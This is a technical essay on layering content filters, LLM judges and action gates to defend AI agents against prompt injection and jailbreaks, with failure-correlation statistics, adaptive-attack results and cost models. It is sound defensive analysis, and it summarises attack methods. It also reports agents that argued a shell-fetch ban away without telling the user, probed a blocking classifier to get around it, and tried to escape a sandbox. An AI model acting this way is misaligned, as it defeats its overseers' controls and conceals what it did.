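A gate's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Yang formed all four possible stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but an extra layer would have caught. In total across the four stacks, with escalations counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22, although the rules alone missed 13.9% of harmful actions and the judges alone missed 13.3% on average. With escalations counted as catches, the gap was smaller, at 31 against 21.

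Improving a layer may also add nothing to what the whole stack catches. An additional set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no action that had got past a stack of three judges. Nearly all the additional catches were in one collection of actions, where all four judges had already caught every one. By contrast, the crude blocklist caught nine actions that had got past the judges.

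*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Yang's additional rules fit this pattern, but they are only one example. To find out whether an improvement helps, an operator has to test the whole stack on the cases that currently get through.

### How far the result holds

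Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. A correlation near zero could mean that there were too few joint misses to detect a connection, so Yang tested whether the data could rule out a substantial one. The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that one gate misses an action when the other also misses it with the odds when the other catches it. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang had decided in advance to accept anything between 0.5 and 2 as close enough. None of the four pairs involving the rules passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with a strong tendency to fail together.

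A second criterion required a correlation below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but Yang rejected the criterion because a pair of judges with clearly related failures also passed.

The result also depends on the mix of test cases, which came from three collections:

- AgentTrust's developers tuned the rules on the first, which has 300 actions.
- They wrote the second, with 630 actions, after fixing a version of the rules, but then added rules for cases that this version had missed.
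- The third has 189 actions in areas such as cloud services and databases, for which nobody had written the default rules.

The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of the first two collections and 46 of 87 (52.9%) in the third. The published figures imply that Opus missed only one of those 87, with escalations counted as catches. The two gates were thus weak on different collections, which lowers their joint miss rate. On the first two collections together, the rules missed 29 of 473 harmful actions and Opus missed 58. If these misses were independent, three or four actions would be expected to get past both gates, but six did.

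A difference this small could be chance. But when Yang compared actions only within the same collection, the combined odds ratios for the four pairs of the rules with a judge ranged from 1.74 to 3.96, all above 1 but none statistically significant. A company whose agent does mostly one kind of work may therefore see more overlap than the pooled figures suggest. On the second collection alone, with escalations counted as misses, the pairs with rules still scored higher (1.66–1.82) than the pairs of judges (1.24–1.46), though most of the intervals overlapped.

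The third collection also shows why layers need to be effective as well as independent. A layer that misses half of all attacks can stop only about half of those that get past the other layer, even if the two fail independently.

Yang then tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of Bash code from an outside benchmark, RedCode-Exec. The rules missed 77% of them and three Claude judges missed 60–73%, counting escalations as misses. To allow for different floors, Yang used a scale on which 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. Pairs combining the rules with a judge scored 0.43–0.49, compared with 0.86–1.10 on the main data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11–0.19. Combining the rules with a judge was still better than using two judges, but by much less than on the main data.

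Changing how escalations are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions for human review, far more than any other gate. Its miss rate is 1.4% if these count as catches, the lowest of the five gates, and 9.8% if they count as misses, similar to Haiku and Opus. Which count is right depends on whether somebody is available to review these actions and reads them carefully, and the study had no human reviewers.

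The provider answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, usually without notice, but this turned out to matter little. Yang later repeated the test with fixed, mostly older versions of the Claude judges. Some miss rates changed greatly, with Sonnet 4.6 missing 21 harmful actions where Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But with escalations counted as misses, pairs of judges still scored 1.20–1.37, and pairs that included the rules scored 1.88–2.18.

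All the rules in the study match text patterns. Yang did not test other deterministic checks, such as Progent's policies or the label checks in FIDES, and these may fail on the same actions as a judge more or less often than the pattern rules do. No attacker in the study adapted to the gates. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then look for wording that also satisfies the judge.

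### Seven layers against jailbreaks

Yang found only one earlier study of correlated failures in a stack of defences for language models. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful answers it should refuse. Their stack protects one small open model, Vicuna-7B, with seven layers:

- two filters that look for unnatural text
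- two probes that read the model's internal activity
- a guard model that classifies prompts
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a layer that tries several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers

An automated search looked for a successful prompt for each of 100 harmful requests, attacking each layer separately.

The first version of the paper reported that failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of layers the team could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. It attributed these correlations to the model that all the layers protect. A later revision disclosed that searches against different layers had used the same random numbers, so they could repeat the same attack and make the layers' failures look more alike than they were.

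In the revised version, the team kept each search separate and also measured a baseline. It ran the search several times against the model with no defence and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. Because no layer was present, this agreement can only come from the requests, some of which are easier to get answered than others, from the model, and from the way the team attacked and graded it.

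All 21 pairs of layers still have positive average correlations. For the fifteen pairs without the guard model, the averages range from 0.49 to 0.65, and the team could not distinguish them from the baseline. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation. The layers don't fail independently, but the data no longer show that particular pairs share a weakness. Shared difficulty is enough to raise the joint miss rate, as in the invented example.

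The revision also affects Yang's paper, which cites the first version. Yang compares the correlations between judges with the earlier range and takes the 0.30 criterion from the lowest value in that range. Yang's own counts of joint misses do not depend on the range or the criterion.

Some of the correlations reflect layers that block few or no attacks more than they reflect shared weaknesses. When the team gave the same 800 attack prompts to every layer, one text filter and one probe blocked none of them, so they always failed together and their failures had a correlation of 1. Two other layers blocked only 7 and 30 of the prompts.

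Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the assembled stack directly. The table shows the results for the six layers without the guard model.

| Measure | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 74% |
| Best single layer | 64.7% |
| Requests on which all six layers failed when attacked separately | 47.3% |
| Six layers attacked together | 57.3% |

Combining the layers helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested. Multiplying the six layers' attack success rates would have predicted a combined rate of about 14%. The model withstands about a quarter of the attacks without any defence, and much of the error in that prediction comes from counting this resistance six times.

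The guard model accounted for most of the full stack's reduction in attack success. By itself, it reduced attack success from 74% to 3%, and all seven layers together reduced it to 2.3%. The difference between 3% and 2.3% is too small to measure reliably. But when a language model rewrote the harmful requests, 19% got past the guard, even though this attack made about one thirtieth as many attempts. A miss rate or correlation measured on one kind of attack may therefore not apply to another. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts in one test.

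### A content check paired with an action gate

Yang's five gates all judge proposed actions, and the layers in the jailbreak study protect a model's answers. Neither study pairs a check on incoming content with a gate on actions, so the score of 2.06 for the rules and Opus cannot be applied to an injection filter and a payment gate. Yang also reviewed designs such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent and found no measurement of how errors at one control relate to errors at another.

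The filter and the gate might miss few of the same attacks, because they check different things. For example, the gate could stop an injected order to delete the customer database even if the filter let it through. However, the false bank notice from Halden Paper got past both. Many such cases would make the covariance in the formula for shared difficulty positive. Using language models for both checks might increase the overlap, since Yang's judges often missed the same actions.

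To measure whether the filter and the gate fail independently, a tester would have to run both without letting either block anything, and record whether the filter flagged each hostile text and whether the gate would have allowed the resulting action. As with Han's layers, the tester would also have to send the gate the harmful actions that the model refused to propose. The joint misses are the attacks that neither control would have stopped.

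Such a test would need many attacks. If two controls each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, both would miss 1%, or between five and six in a set the size of Yang's 560 harmful actions. Six joint misses would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attacks without a joint miss.

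Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when life-critical software must have an extremely low failure rate. They also argue that subjective arguments are too weak to replace the experiments.

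## The argument for combining both kinds, and the objections

Nobody has measured how often a check on incoming content and a gate on actions miss the same attack. The case for using both therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. No single control stops every attack.
2. Content-integrity controls and execution-time controls leave different gaps.
3. An attack has to get past every layer before it does harm.
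4. The extra protection is worth what it costs.

There is strong evidence that no single control is enough. The claim about passing every layer is false as stated, but a weaker version is true. Whether the protection outweighs its drawbacks depends on the agent.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test defences against a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences, one at a time, against attackers who knew the defence and kept trying. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, observed the defence's response and revised the text over many rounds. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

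Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
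| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often on AgentDojo, as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

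In the earlier study *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues measured success rates for a very strong attacker. They allowed a lot of computing time because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much work it would take. When their program attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email would not see. The rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

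All twelve defences depend on a model either resisting hostile text or revealing it through its reaction. MELON examines tool calls, but it has to run the model again to judge them. The study provides strong evidence about filters, marks and training, but much less about gates with fixed rules.

### Injection results for the newest models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, attacks on a browser agent succeeded 3.70% of the time with no safeguards beyond the model itself. The rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. All four models were using extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

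Safeguards around the model reduced these rates further. VentureBeat reports a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic obtained that result with Auto Mode, which scans incoming text and checks the agent's actions. This is the closest published result to a test of both kinds of control together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. With 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

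Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside models that learn to resist it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on these attacks, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect injection. OpenAI found no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. Nasr and colleagues, drawing on earlier work with image models, note that this kind of training has produced real robustness only when it includes a search for new attacks throughout, as OpenAI's does. Even then, the robustness covers only the kinds of attack in the search, so an attacker who works differently from GPT-Red might succeed more often than 0.05% of the time.

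Independent tests also show that no model is immune. In a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian, 2026). Gray Swan has since started a public tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised the best performer, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time and the worst, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time. A company that runs a model like Nemotron on its own servers needs controls outside the model much more than one that uses Gemini.

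Fifteen attempts is not many for a determined attacker. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so most of the later ones added little. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack on the same model failed all 200 times, which suggests that the setting matters as much as the model.

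The success rates of injection attacks fell quickly in 2026, but even a model that resisted every injection would still need other controls. It could make mistakes of its own, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Lemkin's database.

### Whether formal guarantees are an exception

None of the twelve defences resembled CaMeL, FIDES or PerMIT, which enforce rules in ordinary code and have proofs or a provable design. Rewording an attack doesn't help against such a rule, so the automated search that defeated the filters has no partial successes to improve on.

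A proof covers only the property it states, and only if its assumptions hold. These designs assume that somebody has labelled the data correctly, that every relevant action passes through the check, and that the policy matches what the operator wants. An attacker adapting to CaMeL would probably focus less on wording and more on finding a mislabelled data source or a tool the interpreter doesn't control. The main published tests of CaMeL and FIDES used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which give little evidence of how easy such errors are to find.

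The guarantees also do not cover some kinds of harm. Louck's guarantee excludes misleading answers that lead to no consequential action, and Qu and colleagues gave CaMeL no credit for protecting the agent's judgement. Stronger guarantees can prevent useful work, as when CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn.

Formal designs therefore seem to be an exception to the pattern Nasr and colleagues found, in which enough searching produces an attack text that works. But each design's guarantee does not cover some attacks, so the premise that no single control stops every attack still holds.

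### Different gaps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers related to agent security, published up to March 2026. They then checked twelve defence systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, for ten properties that a finished product would need. In the table, partial coverage counts as coverage.

| Property | Systems that address it |
|---|---|
| Checks on tool use | 11 of 12 |
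| Separation of untrusted input | 6 of 12 |
| Expressive policies | 6 of 12 |
| Records for auditing | 4 of 12 |
| Compatibility with existing agents | 4 of 12 |
| Containment of running tools | 2 of 12 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 of 12 |
| Recovery after an attack | 2 of 12 |
| Checks on the origin of tools | 1 of 12 |
| Protection of memory | 0 of 12 |

Eleven systems check tool use and six separate untrusted input, but three in each group do so only partially. The only system that doesn't check tool use is Google's set of defences for Gemini, which works mainly on the model and its input.

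The review shows what designers have built, which is weaker evidence than a test of what each system stops. Its twelve systems also don't include A-MemGuard, a 2025 system that compares an agent's memories with each other. The review's count of zero for memory is therefore true of those twelve systems but not of all the research up to March 2026.

More recent work has begun to fill the gap. PerMIT, MemLineage and Louck's design protect memory, and all three need both kinds of control because their gates rely on a record of where each memory entry came from. This dependence supports the premise better than the table does.

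Existing benchmarks can't show how much the gaps overlap. Chen and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks and found that none measures recovery after an attack or tracks whether actions or memory entries have a verifiable source. Only ASB includes memory poisoning, and it reports whether the attack succeeded but doesn't follow the effects across sessions. Only one of the 50 papers drew mainly on experience with a deployed system.

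Someone could object that the two kinds of control sometimes miss the same attack, as they did with the false bank details from Halden Paper. But the premise requires only that each kind catches some attacks the other misses. In the earlier examples, a gate could stop the injected deletion order that a filter had missed, and only a content check could have caught the misstated notice period.

### Attacks that avoid a layer

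An attack only has to get past the layers in its path. For example, a false answer to a user never passes through the action gate, and a command inside a script may bypass a gate that inspects only tool calls.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes the agent getting around a restriction with no attacker involved. Its standing instructions prohibited fetching web pages with shell commands. When its web tool couldn't open a site, Opus 5 mentioned this rule in its reasoning, argued that it did not apply, and fetched the page with a shell command without telling the user. The restriction on the web tool worked, but only an instruction prohibited using the shell instead.

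Adding a layer therefore helps only if it covers the routes by which harm can occur. For example, five checks on incoming email don't protect an agent from attacks hidden in calendar invitations from strangers.

### Searching for a way through the whole stack

Even when an attack has to pass through every layer, an adaptive attacker can search for one text that gets past them all. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* had to evade a filter and manipulate the model behind it, and they still worked when Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrails. They conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the underlying problem, but they still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

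An attacker can't get past a gate with fixed rules through persuasive wording alone, and must find an action that is both harmful and permitted. If the invoice agent can't email strangers, the attacker might instead send it a false invoice for 180 euros, which is below the approval limit. This attack may still succeed, but it does less damage than stealing the customer database.

Willison's objection to a filter that catches 99% of attacks was that an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Several such filters would only make this take longer, unless someone notices the failed attempts. Let $q$ be the chance that an attempt gets through the whole stack and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt is noticed, after which the operator shuts the attacker out. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before being noticed is

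$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)d}.$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $d = 5\%$, this is about 17%. Adding a layer that reduces $q$ to 0.1% lowers it to about 2%. If nobody watches for failures, $d$ is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds at either value of $q$. Under these assumptions, a lower miss rate helps even against a persistent attacker, provided the operator monitors the layers and responds.

This favours combining both kinds of control, since a filter can lower $q$ and the operator can notice a series of refused tool calls, as David C recommends. However, the formula counts only attempts on the live system. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can practise on it without triggering any alarms. That is easy when the filter is an open model or a public set of rules, but much harder when the attacker can't see how the company has configured its gate.

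### Limits that bound the damage

When an attack gets past every check, a hard limit can still restrict what it achieves. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI compares this to customer service, where an employee may issue refunds but a fixed system caps the amount and flags suspicious patterns. OpenAI applies the same idea to data leaving ChatGPT. A feature called Safe Url is meant to detect when an attack causes the agent to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user exactly what the agent would send and requires their confirmation, or blocks the action.

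A limit restricts only the quantity it covers. Help Net Security reports that in another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The agent cut the price of one item to the permitted minimum of 50 cents. It then listed an expensive new item at the same price, so the minimum provided little protection. It also cancelled another customer's order, which no price limit could have prevented.

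Limits can also stop an agent that is trying to get around them. An early version of Opus 5 tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a technique like one an earlier Anthropic model had used in some of its training environments. The attempt failed because this sandbox did not have the same weakness.

Content checks and hard limits combine in a useful way when harm can be measured in money. Suppose an agent receives $N$ hostile texts a year, a share $r$ of them each lead to one harmful action, and a hard limit keeps the loss from any one action to at most $M$. The expected yearly loss is then at most

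$$N \times r \times M.$$

If 100 hostile texts arrive in a year, 2% get past the filter and the limit is 1,000 euros per attack, the bound on losses is 2,000 euros a year. A filter that let through half as many would halve the bound, as would halving the limit. This calculation doesn't assume that the filter and the limit fail independently, as multiplying the miss rates of two detectors does, because the limit applies to every attack that gets through.

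The bound has gaps. A successful attacker may send more texts, which raises $N$, and the harm from a leaked medical record has no natural maximum. But the calculation gives a more defensible version of the third premise, which is that content checks can make harmful actions rarer and hard limits can reduce the damage they do, even though an attacker may never have to defeat every layer.

### Delay and maintenance

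The delay that a layer adds depends mainly on whether it calls a language model. A fixed rule takes very little time. If an agent makes six tool calls during a task, and an LLM judge takes one second to read each result and another to check each action, the task will take 12 seconds longer if the checks run one after another. A user waiting for an answer would notice this delay, but it would hardly matter for an agent that processes invoices overnight.

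Maintenance is a larger burden because attacks change. In a post on Gemini in its office products, Google describes a continuing programme to find and catalogue new attacks through work inside and outside the company. OpenAI has what it calls a rapid response loop, in which an automated attacker finds weaknesses and developers train the agent against them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. Most companies that only use agents couldn't run such programmes, so they depend on their supplier for this part of the defence. They still have to maintain their own lists and policies, as Salesforce's expired domain shows.

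A layer can also become nearly useless without anyone noticing. Anthropic published results for an older browser agent under automated attacks that combined many known techniques. The results cover the model alone, with its old safeguards, and with improved safeguards.

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
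| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

For Opus 4.5, the old safeguards stopped about one in twenty of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. That difference could be due to chance, since each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improved safeguards stopped more than four in five. Both setups had two layers, so counting layers would not have revealed the difference in protection.

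### False assurance and interference between layers

An operator who trusts a stack of controls may give the agent more access than is safe. Nasr and colleagues warn that good results on fixed attacks create a false sense of security, and a test of the whole stack can mislead in the same way as a test of one filter. For instance, if an operator removes a spending cap because an injection filter scored 99% on a benchmark, adding the filter may have increased the damage an attacker can do.

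The IAEA has a rule against running a reactor with one level of defence missing. For an agent, a similar rule might mean that payments stop when the log fails, even if the gate still works.

Layers can also weaken each other. Some of Anthropic's classifiers pass a request to Opus 4.8 when they detect a risk. In tests, Opus 5 with this safeguard was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaved somewhat worse. Testing either model separately would not have shown this effect. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer overall, since Opus 4.8 is less capable.

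### False alarms add up

If two checks each flag 5% of harmless work, their false alarms are independent and either check can stop the agent, the share that the agent loses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^2 = 9.75\%.$$

Five checks that each flag 5% of harmless work would together stop 22.6% of it if their errors were independent. The total depends on how much those errors overlap, as it does for missed attacks. Two such checks would stop 5% of harmless work if they always flagged the same items, and 10% if they never did.

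Less overlap between checks improves security but makes the agent less useful. An operator wants the checks to miss different attacks, which favours combining different kinds. But those checks will probably also raise false alarms on different harmless tasks. If each one wrongly flags 5% of harmless tasks, the total is likely to be closer to 10% than to 5%. Nobody has measured this for a content filter paired with an action gate.

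False alarms also accumulate during a task. If every document and tool call is checked, an agent that reads four documents and makes three tool calls goes through seven checks. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the alarms are independent, 6.8% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm.

A false alarm can also prompt a harmless agent to find a way past the control. Anthropic describes a case in which a classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of Opus 5. The agent ran the classifier locally, tested parts of its input to find what was triggering it, and worked around the problem, as an adaptive attacker would. Attempts to circumvent classifiers or network restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

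An outsider may be able to cause false alarms deliberately. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Tracebit used this effect for defence. Its researchers placed short texts in decoy credentials to trigger the safety refusals of any attacking agent that read them. Agents using five leading models reached at least one attack goal in 91% of runs without the texts and 15% with them. Attackers may be able to use the same idea, so a company should expect that someone might try to stop its agents in a similar way.

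### Avoiding some of the cost

Combining the two kinds of control can reduce the number of interruptions. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 harmless emails and a filter wrongly flags 50 of them. If the filter blocks those emails, the agent loses all 50. The runtime could instead let the agent read them but require approval for any payment based on a flagged email. If one email in ten leads to a payment, whether flagged or not, a person would have to approve about five payments and the agent would lose no emails.

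This is a simple use of trust labels, but a hostile email that the filter correctly flags now reaches the model, so the gate has to catch every consequential action that results. The gate would not stop misleading advice. The method is better suited to an agent whose main risk is making payments than to one whose main job is answering questions.

Whether another layer is worth adding depends on the harm it prevents and the work it interrupts. Suppose that each year a layer would prevent one loss of 1,000 euros but wrongly interrupt 500 harmless tasks, each costing 3 euros in staff time. The company would spend 1,500 euros to save 1,000. If the layer instead prevented a loss of 50,000 euros, it would be well worth adding. Most companies can estimate the interruptions more easily than the number of attacks, because they can count false alarms during a trial week.

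### Disagreements about priorities

Most organisations that give advice on agents recommend several layers of controls, including Google, Microsoft, AWS and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Qi and colleagues recommend the same in their survey. This advice is based mostly on the companies' experience and the known weakness of individual controls, since no one has published a comparison of complete stacks with and without each kind of control.

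Google uses both kinds of control for Gemini. It trains the model on attacks, filters incoming content, gives the model extra instructions, removes suspicious links, asks users for confirmation and issues notices about attacks it has stopped. According to ITPro, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it combines training against new attacks with safeguards in the surrounding system. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also strengthened isolation and began monitoring the model's full record of work, including its reasoning, during internal development and use. Anthropic's published figures are the most useful for judging layers, because they give results for the same model with and without safeguards.

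OWASP ranks prompt injection first among security risks for applications that use language models, according to Blockchain News. The leader of OWASP's memory guard project calls the guard's detectors only a first layer. According to Help Net Security's summary, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders can at best reduce the likelihood or the impact of prompt injection. Content checks mainly reduce the likelihood, and limits on actions mainly reduce the impact, so this is also a reason to use both.

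Critics of probabilistic filters, including Willison, accept the need for protection but put little trust in content checks. Security researcher Johann Rehberger points out that untrusted data influences a model's output as soon as a system includes it in the prompt. Cisco's researchers similarly conclude that the security perimeter has to move outside the model. In their tests of 15 models, described in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the independent contests also found that every model fails sometimes.

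Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, prioritises default-deny at the tool call, meaning the agent may make only calls that a rule explicitly allows. Han, however, calls labelling at entry the most decisive layer in the tests. Han's labels made the greatest difference to how often one model followed an attack, whereas a default-deny rule limits what can happen if the model follows it anyway.

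An operator can write a default-deny rule without knowing how the model will behave, while a warning label helps only if the model follows it. That is a good reason to start with the rule when an agent can spend money, send messages or delete files. An agent that only answers questions from stored documents may have no risky tool calls to deny, so its operator would do better to start by protecting the documents and memory.
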